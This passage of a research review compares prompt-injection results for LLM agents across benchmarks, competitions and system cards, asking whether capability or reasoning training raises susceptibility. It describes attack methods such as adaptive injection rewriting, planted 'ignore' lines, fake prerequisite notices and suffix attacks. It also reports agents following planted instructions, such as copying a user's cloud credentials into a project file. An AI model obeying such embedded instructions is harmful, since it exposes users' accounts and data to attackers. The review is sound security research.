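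The two Qwen models differ by much more. The larger one carried out single-step attacks about a quarter as often as the smaller one, but its ASR for data theft was twice as high. Which model looks safer therefore depends on which type of attack is tested. The length of the attack probably doesn't fully explain this difference. Zhan and colleagues note that agents generally fetch private data more readily than they take directly harmful actions, and attribute this to the greater harm those actions cause. A larger model may be better at recognizing that unlocking a door for a stranger is dangerous.

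Recognizing danger may matter more in InjecAgent than in AgentDojo, because InjecAgent's agent prompt prohibits harmful tool use. A model could therefore score as more resistant because it is better at following its standing instructions.

Over all 1,054 cases, ASR is 23.7% for GPT-3.5 and 23.6% for GPT-4. Among the agents that usually produced interpretable output, Llama2-70B has the highest ASR, 86.9%, but it was not the most capable model in the group. InjecAgent thus provides little evidence that more capable models are hijacked more often in general. It does support Debenedetti and colleagues' explanation of their own result, since capability raises ASR most clearly when the attacker's task has a second step.

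### Prompted agents and fine-tuned agents

InjecAgent also includes what looks like a test of training. Besides the prompted agents, Zhan and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for tool calling, which produce tool calls in a fixed format and don't need the explanatory prompt.

| Model | Prompted: ASR | Fine-tuned: ASR | Prompted, with "ignore" line | Fine-tuned, with "ignore" line |
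|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 3.8% | 39.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4 | 23.6% | 6.6% | 47.0% | 7.1% |

(The running text of the paper swaps the fine-tuned figures of 3.8% and 6.6%. The separate results for the two kinds of attack agree with the order given here.)

The fine-tuned agents were much more resistant because their follow rate was lower. For data theft, it fell from 32.7% to 10.1% in GPT-4 and from 37.6% to 5.7% in GPT-3.5, while the completion rate rose to 100% for both. So these agents were better at calling tools and less likely to obey the attacker, which is the opposite of what the training claim predicts.

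In one failed attack, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 found a note that asked for permanent access to the user's smart lock. It treated the request as information, quoting it to the user as the note's content without objecting or mentioning the danger. Claude 2, a prompted agent, recognized a similar request as a security risk and declined to act without the user's confirmation. Both responses count as resistance, but they are different skills, and training could strengthen one without the other.

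The contrast is still weak evidence about training because the two groups also differ in format. A prompted agent writes its reasoning, tool calls and final answer as labeled lines of ordinary text, and it reads tool results in the same form. An agent fine-tuned for tool calling receives tool results in a dedicated field, which may help it tell data from instructions. A model that supports the tool-calling format can also be run as a prompted agent, so a difference between the two modes need not come from a difference in weights.

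It is also unclear what the fine-tuning contained. OpenAI may have included examples of ignoring instructions in tool outputs, or the tool-calling versions may have had other safety training. There were also only two such agents. Zhan and colleagues list this among their limitations and call for more studies of models fine-tuned for tools.

Even a perfectly matched comparison of this kind would test supervised fine-tuning, not outcome-based reinforcement learning. A fine-tuned model could learn to ignore stray instructions if the people who wrote its example tool calls never obeyed any. The InjecAgent result shows that agents can become good at calling tools without becoming easy to hijack, but it can't show whether this also holds when agents are rewarded for finishing tasks.

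One other pair of models in the results is relevant to training. Judging by their names, Nous-Mixtral-SFT and Nous-Mixtral-DPO are the same model after supervised fine-tuning and after a further round of preference training. Both used the same kind of prompt. The DPO model had a lower ASR on the plain attacks (43.6% against 49.8%) but a higher one when the attack included the "ignore" line (72.5% against 59.8%). This is chat training, not agent training, and a single pair proves little, but it shows that the direction of a before-and-after difference could depend on the wording of the attack.

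### AgentDojo with newer models

The trend in the 2024 scores doesn't extend reliably to newer models. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran AgentDojo's built-in attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 in the banking, Slack and travel environments. Without an attack, the model completed 70.2% of user tasks, about the same as GPT-4o in 2024. The attack succeeded 0.3% of the time, compared with 47.7% for GPT-4o. The sets of tasks differ somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain that gap.

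A model can therefore be as capable as GPT-4o without being as easy to hijack. Developers have since begun training models specifically to resist injections, and the wording of this attack has been public since 2024, so a low score on it may be weak evidence of resistance to other attacks. Also, if every new model scores close to zero on an old attack, the benchmark can't show whether the more capable ones are more or less susceptible.

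AutoDojo addresses this by adapting the attack to its target. A second language model is given the injections tried so far and their success rates. It analyzes why they failed, writes a new one, and is given the number of user tasks in which the agent followed it. After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the injection that succeeded most often. The attacking model has no access to the target model's weights and no information about which defense is in place.

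Against GPT-4o-mini with no defense, this method reached an ASR of 52.4%, compared with 23.1% for the best of four earlier adaptive attacks. It reached 28.0% with the PIGuard filter, which completely blocked AgentDojo's built-in attack. Ma and colleagues tested five models this way, along with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which they describe as a frontier model popular for agent work. They conclude that fixed attacks overstate how well many defenses work. But they set out to compare defenses, not models of different capability, so their results don't update the correlation AgentDojo found in 2024.

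They also sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the agent must take from outside content. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies everything. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, the agent must get the amount and payee from the file. If the user asks it to do everything on a to-do list at a web address, it must get even the actions from the page. AgentDojo's built-in attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o-mini in 43.3% of cases for the first type of task, 63.9% for the second and 87.5% for the third. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 36.2%, 54.6% and 83.3%.

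So a model's attack success rate depends a good deal on which tasks the benchmark contains. The agents were also most vulnerable on tasks they could complete only by following instructions in what they read. Rewarding success on these tasks would favor following embedded text, but the results for finished models don't show that such a reward caused the vulnerability.

A ranking of models can also change when the tasks and the injection stay the same but the injection is placed somewhere else. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo's four environments. It placed an identical injection either in a tool's output, as in the original benchmark, or in the tool's description, which the agent reads before deciding which tool to call.

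The average attack success rate was similar for injections in tool outputs (37.5%) and tool descriptions (31.5%), but individual models' rates differed widely between the two. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 8.8% on outputs to 74.6% on descriptions, GPT-5.4 rose from 0% to 29.4%, and GPT-4.1 fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. The 13 models form 78 pairs, and in 35 of them (44.9%), the model that was safer in one location was less safe in the other. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs.

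Some of these reversals probably involve models with nearly equal scores, whose order could change with a few cases. Several models faced only 25 attack cases in the Slack environment. But noise can't explain the whole result, because when Sakib and colleagues used three of the environments to predict which location would be riskier for a model in the fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time. They used only one main type of attack text, and other texts might produce more or less agreement.

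The two rankings barely agree, so capability can't be the main reason for the differences between these models in both locations. If ASR rose steeply with capability in both, each ranking would follow the order of capability, and the two would largely agree. Capability could still be an important reason for the differences in tool outputs, the only location that Debenedetti and colleagues tested when they found AgentDojo's original trend.

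## Does the pattern hold for browser, computer-use and coding agents?

Tests of browser, computer-use and coding agents mostly don't reproduce AgentDojo's trend. AgentDojo's agents call ready-made functions, such as one that sends an email, whereas a browser agent clicks and types on web pages, a computer-use agent does the same across a whole desktop, and a coding agent runs commands in a terminal. In these settings, more capable models seem better at finishing an attack once they have started it, but they don't consistently start more attacks. How the developer trained the model seems to matter more than how capable it is.

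### Browser agents that start attacks and don't finish them

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) tests prompt injections against browser agents on working copies of GitLab, a code-hosting service, and Reddit, a forum. The attacker can post only what an ordinary visitor could, such as an issue or a comment, and can't change the rest of the page or see inside the agent. The user's tasks are deliberately easy, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue. The 21 attacker goals are often harder, such as deleting the user's project, changing the account's email address, or creating an access token (a code that lets its holder into the account) and sending it to the attacker's website. The planted text claims that the agent must do the attacker's task before it can complete the user's.

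Evtimov and colleagues measured how often the attack diverted the agent from the user's task and how often the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Because the test sends the agent to the page with the injection, the diversion rate is close to a follow rate.

The attacks diverted the agents in 16% to 86% of trials, depending on the agent, but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%, according to an early version of the paper's abstract. Evtimov and colleagues call this gap "security by incompetence". The agents included Anthropic's computer-use agent, one built on GPT-4o, and simple tool-calling agents built on GPT-4o-mini and o1, both of which OpenAI had trained to rank some sources of instructions above others.

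Later work sometimes confuses the follow rate with the attack success rate (ASR). *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), for example, gives WASP's attack success rates as 16% to 86%. Those are follow rates as defined here, and the ASR was far lower.

Evtimov and colleagues warn that more capable agents might be less secure if developers don't add protections. Their results support that warning on completion, but don't show whether a more capable agent would also follow more injections.

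### Nineteen models in a terminal

*INFUSE*, by Thuy Dung Nguyen and colleagues at Vanderbilt University, covers enough models to look for a correlation. Agents work in a sealed container, issuing one terminal command per turn, on 40 tasks such as fixing a bug, installing a program's dependencies or writing documentation. The 56 attack scenarios range from leaking credentials to weakening file permissions and installing a malicious package. The injections are in documentation, configuration files, file names or command output, where the agent is likely to read them. *INFUSE* runs each attack only on tasks with a suitable place for it, for a total of 26,220 trials without defenses.

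Nguyen and colleagues scored each trial in two ways. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the record of the run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions, even partly. A program also checked for concrete traces of the attack, such as a changed credentials file. On average across the 19 models, the judge found influence in 19.6% of trials and the program found traces in 15.4%. The judge's rate is closer to a follow rate because it includes attacks that the agent began and abandoned, while the program's rate is closer to ASR as defined here.

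The table shows models from the same families. Benign utility is the judge's score on the same tasks without an attack.

| Model | Benign utility | Judged ASR | Program's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 62.5% | 18.7% | 11.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.5% | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.0% | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.5% | 20.9% | 14.6% |
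| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.5% | 25.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |

Attackers hijacked the larger model less often in the Llama and Gemma families, but more often in the Qwen2.5 family. They hijacked Qwen3 4B less often than either Qwen2.5 model, though it is also from a newer generation, so its size may not be the reason.

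OpenAI's models differ even more. GPT-5's judged ASR is three times that of the much weaker GPT-5-Nano, which fits the correlation claim. But GPT-5.4 has the same benign utility as GPT-5 and less than half its judged ASR. The program's rates for these two models are closer together, so the judge's figures may overstate the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

GPT-5's behavior is consistent with the argument that rewarding agents for obedience makes them more susceptible to prompt injection. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often mistook injected instructions for legitimate prerequisites and carried them out alongside the user's task. It still finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so nearly all of those runs would have earned full reward if the reward depended only on that task.

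GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern as GPT-5. In one run, it was supposed to remove insecure cryptography from a project, and the output of its first command contained a fake notice that an access review was required. The model reasoned that it had to check the user's cloud credentials before changing the code, copied them into a project file, and then resumed the task. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini before its first reasoning models, so a model probably doesn't need heavy reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to make this mistake.

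### Capability and the length of a run

Nguyen and colleagues compared judged ASR with scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The correlation is −0.28, so models with better scores were slightly harder to hijack. This is weak evidence because, with only 16 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this large more than a quarter of the time. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the three models with the highest benign utility.

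Success on the benchmark's own tasks measures an agent's competence better than an academic quiz does. For the 18 models with a benign score, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.07 between benign utility and judged ASR, but about 0.46 between benign utility and the program's ASR. As in InjecAgent, capability correlates more strongly with finishing attacks than with starting them. The program found traces of the attack about half as often as the judge flagged compromise for Llama 3.2 3B, and almost as often for GPT-5.

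Some of that 0.46 may come from scoring errors. The program sometimes counts an ordinary command that looks like part of an attack, and a capable agent may run more such commands. This could explain why GPT-5.4 scores higher with the program than with the judge. The judge makes the opposite mistake. It missed 24 of the 60 runs in which human reviewers thought the agent had complied, although Nguyen and colleagues had deliberately filled the review sample with disputed cases.

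The number of steps a model took on the tasks without an attack predicted its judged ASR better than its MMLU-Pro score did. Models that took more steps tended to have higher ASRs, with a correlation of about 0.50 across models. An obvious explanation is that a model reads more files in a longer run, so it has more chances to encounter the injection and act on it.

Across 21,532 runs, the correlation between run length and compromise is about zero after adjusting for each model's own average. This suggests that exposure is not the full explanation, because if it were, any one model's long runs would also end in compromise more often than its short ones.

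Attackers may hijack models that average more steps more often even if longer runs are not themselves riskier. Suppose one model averages ten steps and another thirty, and attackers hijack the first in 10% of its runs and the second in 30%, with each model's rate the same for short and long runs. These figures give no reason to expect that stopping the second model after ten steps would lower its rate to 10%. Some other difference between the models would have to explain the gap. For example, models that take longer might look around more before they start and treat more of what they read as a step to complete.

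The two correlations rule out the simple exposure explanation, but not every effect of run length. Obeying an injection lengthens a run, while an injection that makes the agent give up shortens it, and these effects could cancel out. A model's long runs also tend to come from different tasks than its short ones. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.50 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nguyen and colleagues say they have not shown a causal effect of longer runs.

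### How much depends on the test

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest judged ASR, 3.2%, but this is not evidence that it resists injection, because INFUSE stops runs that exceed a spending limit and Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly hit that limit. An agent that stops early has less time to find the injection or act on it. The limit probably also explains why Sonnet 4.6 completed fewer tasks without an attack (62.5%) than Claude Haiku 4.5 did (75.0%), although Haiku is the less capable model line.

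Results varied even more by task than by model. The average judged attack success rate ranged from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical-writing task. The prompt mattered nearly as much as the task. On a selection of especially vulnerable tasks, the average fell from 58.2% to 14.3% when the prompt told five models to ignore any instructions they found in files or outputs, and this warning was repeated after every command.

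All of these figures come from one simple harness. To test whether the attacks worked elsewhere, Nguyen and colleagues reran cases in which the attack had succeeded, using the same model, task and attack in two commercial harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The attack succeeded again in only 102 of 456 cases (22.4%).

That drop overstates the protection the commercial harnesses give. Some of the attacks would probably have failed on a second try in the original harness too, because agents' behavior varies between runs. GPT-4o-mini also completed the user's task in only 20.5% of its replayed runs in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex, compared with 62.6% of all its attacked runs in the original harness. An agent that rarely completes the user's task in a harness may also be unable to complete the attacker's. The absolute rates in INFUSE therefore apply to its own harness,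 and the models could rank differently in another one.

### The Gray Swan competition

INFUSE uses attacks that its researchers wrote in advance, but an attacker who can revise a failed attack is more dangerous. Participants could do this in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, which Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 were for tool-using agents, 15 for coding agents and 8 for computer-use agents.

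An attack usually succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final reply. The competition's attack success rate (ASR) is therefore lower than the rate of harmful actions alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment requirement in about 53% of those, for an ASR of 8.5%, the highest in the competition. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%.

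Attacks succeeded most often against tool-using agents (4.8% of attempts), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were easier to attack in computer use than in tool use, with Gemini's rates at 16.2% and 8.9%. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding had the lowest rate because they built those scenarios from real coding sessions, which may resemble the material developers use in safety training. If so, the lower rate reflects training on similar material, and coding agents may not be safer in general.

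Dziemian and colleagues measured capability by published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Models with higher scores had slightly lower ASRs, but the correlation of −0.31 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or weakly positive, but it is unlikely to be as high as the 0.73 between utility and ASR in AgentDojo's 2024 results.

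Models with similar GPQA scores also had very different attack success rates (ASRs). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85%, but attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often (8.5% vs. 4.8%). Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were harder to hijack, with ASRs of 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite likewise had a higher GPQA score and a lower ASR than Nova 1 Premier. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe affect its robustness more than its capability does.

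The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison has weaknesses. GPQA tests scientific reasoning, and a model can be good at that without being a good agent. The organizers also turned off thinking, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, for all but three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The model with the highest attack success rate was one of those three. Within the Claude family, Haiku had thinking on while Sonnet and Opus had it off, so capability alone may not explain the difference between them.

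Participants also chose which models to attack, though the site hid the models' names. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 received 12,000. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a few skilled attackers could have shifted the results. Because ASR here is successes divided by attempts, a model's rate also rises when someone finds a method that works and keeps reusing it. Uneven effort is less likely to have produced the ranking, however, because most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and the number of people who attacked a model showed no clear relation to its ASR.

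In a second experiment, Dziemian and colleagues tested all 13 models and two additional ones on nearly the same attacks. They selected 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded and reran them on each model, except that models that can't process images faced only 2,449 of them. Opus 4.5 was again the most resistant, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. The most vulnerable were Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%).

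One of the additions was Gemini 3 Pro, Google's successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 16% of the attacks worked on it. The comparison favors the newer model, because participants had developed 344 of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. But that can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 344 had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 37% of the remaining attacks would have worked on it too, compared with at most 18% on Gemini 3 Pro.

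### Successive models on the same test

Developers also publish attack rates in system cards, documents that report how a model did in safety tests. These rates are hard to use for following a line of models over time, because each depends heavily on the test that produced it. Claude Opus 4.5's ASR was 0.5% in the competition, 2.5% on the rerun attacks and 8.0% in an Anthropic test of browser agents. On an older Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time and at least one of a hundred attempts succeeded 63% of the time.

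Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results for four Anthropic models on the same tests. The figures below are for models with thinking on and without the extra filters Anthropic adds in its products. The first column gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks. The other columns give the share of individual attempts that succeeded.

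| Model | Gray Swan, 15 tries | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Opus 5 is far more resistant than Opus 4.8 in every column. Some of the improvement in coding may come from the test itself, because Anthropic's automated attacker had practised on earlier models and had not adapted to the latest ones. For computer use, the attacker practised directly on the test cases, but there were only 14, and all the successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one case.

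Which model is more vulnerable depends on the kind of agent. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 are about equally hard to hijack in coding. In the browser, hijacking attempts succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5, but in computer use Sonnet 5 was more vulnerable. A single ranking of the models by capability can't explain both the browser and computer-use results.

Earlier comparisons also show improvement, though not at every step. In the browser test that gave 8.0% for Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured 13.8% for both Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, gives single-attempt rates in computer use of 17.8% for Opus 4.6, 12.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.43% for Mythos Preview. VentureBeat reports the same 17.8% for Opus 4.6 and adds that no attack on that model succeeded in coding.

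Comparing figures from different cards can suggest a false trend. In the browser test reported for Mythos Preview, attackers succeeded in 1 of 148 scenarios, while in the Opus 5 card they succeeded in 71 of 129 against Mythos 5. The scenarios changed between the two tests, so these figures alone can't show whether the newer model is easier to hijack or the test is harder.

Comparisons for other developers' models are scarcer. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what the large developers had published. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services such as a mailbox. Google had published no injection figures for its Gemini 3 models. Neither source gives results for a series of models on one test.

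Anthropic's card partly fills this gap for OpenAI by including OpenAI's models in the Gray Swan benchmark. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so resistance hardly changed between them. The two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were easier to hijack (30.4% and 43.9%). A competitor ran these tests on the public versions of OpenAI's models, which may have included extra protections. That makes the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results hard to interpret, but it matters less for comparisons among OpenAI's own models.

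The best comparison of Google models on the same test comes from the rerun of the competition's attacks, where the attack success rate fell from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro.

### What released models can establish about training

These comparisons show that gains in an agent's abilities don't always make it easier to hijack. GPT-5.4 does the tasks in INFUSE as well as GPT-5 but obeys fewer injections by the judge's count. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 5 are more resistant than the models they replaced. The complete training process, including whatever made them better agents, did not leave these models more susceptible on these tests.

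Training on agent tasks is one part of that process, and hardening against injection can mask its effect. If the agent tasks raised a new model's ASR by 10 points and the hardening lowered it by 15, the model would look 5 points safer. A rise in ASR would not establish the effect of the agent tasks either.

In INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues tested two Llama models alongside versions that other researchers had trained to resist injection. This hardening reduced judged ASR from 25.8% to 11.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Without it, the two models differed by less than 4 points. Hardening therefore changed ASR several times more than model size did, and differences in hardening could hide an effect of agentic training when comparing models from different developers.

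Comparing model sizes within one generation of a family removes some of this confusion, since a developer probably trains the small and large versions in similar ways. But these comparisons can't test whether training agents to complete tasks makes them more susceptible to prompt injection, because that requires comparing models of the same size that were trained differently.

Adding more models would help less than it seems. Models from one developer share data and methods, so INFUSE's 19 models are closer to six independent training recipes than to 19. Developers also rarely publish how much reinforcement learning on agent tasks a model received, so researchers can correlate ASR with a quiz score or a success rate, but not with the amount of that training.

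The INFUSE results show that a comparison of two checkpoints would have to tightly control other factors, such as the tasks and the prompt. Judged ASR differed by 47 points between the safest and the most dangerous task and by 44 points between two versions of the prompt, but by only 14 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Researchers who changed the tasks or the prompt between checkpoints could therefore find a larger gap than the one between those two models, even if training had not changed the agent's obedience.

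## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning make models easier or harder to hijack?

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train models to do this largely through outcome-based reinforcement learning, much of it on math and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Reasoning models are the most widely released products of such training, and researchers have compared several of them with chat models from the same family. The best-matched pair shows almost no difference on indirect injection. On other attacks, the reasoning model sometimes does better than the chat model and sometimes worse.

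If rewarding obedience is what makes models easier to hijack, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems should have little direct effect, because these problems rarely contain instructions from third parties. It could still have an indirect effect in either direction. A model that learns to use every condition in a problem may treat a planted sentence as another condition, or it may use the extra reasoning steps to notice that the sentence is out of place. Training on tool use could have an effect even if reasoning training had none, because tool-use tasks do contain embedded instructions.

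### DeepSeek's R1 and V3

DeepSeek released V3, a chat model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, a month later. Both are old by now, but they are the same size and were trained from the same base model, so neither scale nor pretraining can explain a difference between them.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared the two on five tests of whether a model follows its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The table gives each model's score.

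| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a realistic system prompt, often against the user's request | 50.2% | 46.9% |
| Staying on task after many examples of an unrelated task | 48.0% | 69.0% |
| Keeping rules that the user tries to get around | 47.1% | 56.6% |
| Guarding an access code | 49.3% | 56.4% |
| Meeting precise constraints on the answer | 73.8% | 74.7% |

R1 did clearly better at ignoring distractions, keeping rules and guarding the code. The small differences on the other two tests could be due to chance.

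The detailed scores suggest that R1 improved partly by becoming more reluctant to act. When a user's message straightforwardly conflicted with a rule, R1 respected prohibitions in 92.0% of cases, against 61.8% for V3, but it did what a rule required slightly less often (39.2% against 42.0%). It also blocked more attempts to steal the access code or get in without it, but admitted fewer users who gave the right code (72.0% against 82.0%). A model that had only become more reluctant would show much the same pattern, so these results don't establish that R1 is better at recognizing whose instructions to follow.

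In all five tests, any conflict is between the developer and the user, and nobody plants instructions in a document. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both direct and indirect injection in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, using 251 text prompts from the security benchmark CyberSecEval. Indirect injections succeeded 60.9% of the time against R1 and 61.8% against V3. Direct injections succeeded more often against R1 (34.7%) than against V3 (26.5%).

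The published percentages imply about 55 indirect cases and 196 direct ones. With so few indirect cases, the test could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. The eight-point gap on direct injection falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it is in the opposite direction from the result of the access-code test, where R1 resisted direct attacks better than V3.

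In Zhou and colleagues' other pair of models, direct injections succeeded 15.8% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B and 33.7% of the time against R1-70b. The paper says that direct injections succeed nearly twice as often against reasoning models as against the others, but this is true only of that pair. Indirect injections succeeded 58.2% of the time against both models. R1-70b is a distilled model, meaning that DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama 3.3 to imitate reasoning that R1 had generated.

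In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the success rate of direct attacks rose most after supervised fine-tuning, and the model that got worse was not itself trained with an outcome reward. They suspect that the fine-tuning eroded Llama's earlier safety training. If direct attacks also succeeded more often against a model after reinforcement learning, the cause could be the same erosion rather than the reward.

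### Different attacks, different answers

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three pairs of models, each with a chat model and a reasoning model, on 35 kinds of attack prompt, sampling each prompt three times per model. On average, attacks succeeded slightly less often against the reasoning models (42.5% versus 45.5%). The gaps are much larger when the results are averaged by type of attack, and even within a type, the pairs differ widely. The table gives the chat model's attack success rate (ASR) first, then the reasoning model's.

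| Attack | Average | DeepSeek | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt injection | 67.4% → 58.2% | 52.0% → 52.6% | 68.1% → 54.1% | 82.0% → 68.0% |
| Adversarial suffix | 7.7% → 29.9% | 0% → 47.4% | 0% → 42.3% | 23.1% → 0% |
| Tree of attacks | 30.8% → 63.0% | 3.7% → 81.5% | 40.7% → 81.5% | 48.1% → 25.9% |

A suffix attack appends a string of tokens to a prompt to change how the model responds. A tree of attacks is an automated search for prompts that get past a model's safety training. Krishna and colleagues used only one probe for each, compared with six for generic injection, so the most striking differences are based on the fewest probes.

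One possible explanation is that reasoning models may be vulnerable to suffixes because they interpret everything in the prompt as meaningful. The results for the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs fit this explanation, but the Llama pair shows the opposite, and the experiment did not test the explanation separately.

The nine-point advantage of reasoning models on generic injection comes entirely from Qwen and Llama. R1 and V3, the pair that shares a base model, performed equally well, as they did on indirect injection in Zhou and colleagues' test. None of these models used tools, and an attack succeeded if it changed what the model wrote. A model that writes the wrong thing in reply to a single prompt would not necessarily carry out a series of harmful actions as an agent.

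### How well matched are the pairs?

All of these comparisons change something besides reinforcement learning.

| Models compared | What they share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and V3 | Base model and size | Training after the base model, including any safety training; use of thinking |
| R1-70b and Llama 3.3 70B | R1-70b starts from Llama's weights | Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning; use of thinking |
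| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Architecture and size | Coding specialization, other data, possibly safety training; use of thinking |
| Nemotron Super 49B and Llama 3.3 70B | Model family | Size, developer, data, probably safety training; use of thinking |
| o3-mini and GPT-4o | Developer | Largely undisclosed |

R1 and V3 come closest to a controlled comparison of reasoning training, but DeepSeek trained them separately from the same base model, with different data. Mu and colleagues caution that developers have published little about how they train reasoning models differently from other models. Differences in safety data could explain R1's better scores on prohibitions or its worse score on direct injection.

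The Qwen pair compares a model specialized in programming with a general reasoning model, so the 14-point gain on generic injection may reflect the general model's broader training data. In the Llama pair, Nvidia trained the reasoning model and Meta trained the chat model, and the two also differ in size. That pair is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training, but it makes up a third of every average in *Weakest Link in the Chain*.

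OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o are a less closely matched pair than R1 and V3. In Mu and colleagues' tests, o3-mini was far better than GPT-4o at ignoring distractions (81.5% against 54.6%) but only about as good at following rules and protecting the access code. Mu and colleagues think reasoning may help a model find the relevant instruction in a long text more than it helps resolve a conflict between instructions. Resisting an injection often requires both. R1's advantage over V3 was also largest on distractions, which gives this idea some support.

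It is clear which training changed the distilled model's weights, but that training was imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's released checkpoints allow closer comparisons between stages of training.

### Training or thinking time?

A reasoning model has different weights from a chat model because of its training, and it generates many more tokens before it acts. Researchers can isolate the effect of the extra tokens by varying the length of a single model's reasoning.

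In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how much computation two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spent on reasoning. In their injection test, the model received a factual question and a web page that contained the answer, along with added instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". As the model spent more computation on reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. It also approached zero when the model read a series of web results and the injection was in the last one. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

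The result is encouraging, but the attacker asked only for a keyword, which a model can write without planning, so extra thinking couldn't help it do what the attacker wanted. Extra thinking could help in another of their experiments, where the attacker tried to make the model answer a mathematics problem with seven times the correct result. The attack's success rate rose at first as the model thought longer, and only later fell toward zero. Zaremba and colleagues believe the model couldn't fully carry out the attacker's pattern with very little computation. In the terms used for agents, longer thinking raised the completion rate before it lowered the follow rate.

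Zaremba and colleagues also say that to respond safely, a model must separate its input into parts, such as data and instructions. There must be a rule about which content to obey, and the model must know the rule and apply it to the case at hand. Their evidence indicates that longer thinking helps a model apply the rule. But it doesn't supply a missing rule, and it helped little on requests where the policy itself was ambiguous. An agent reading a README faces that kind of ambiguity, because some of the instructions in the file are part of its task.

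An attacker can also try to shorten the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

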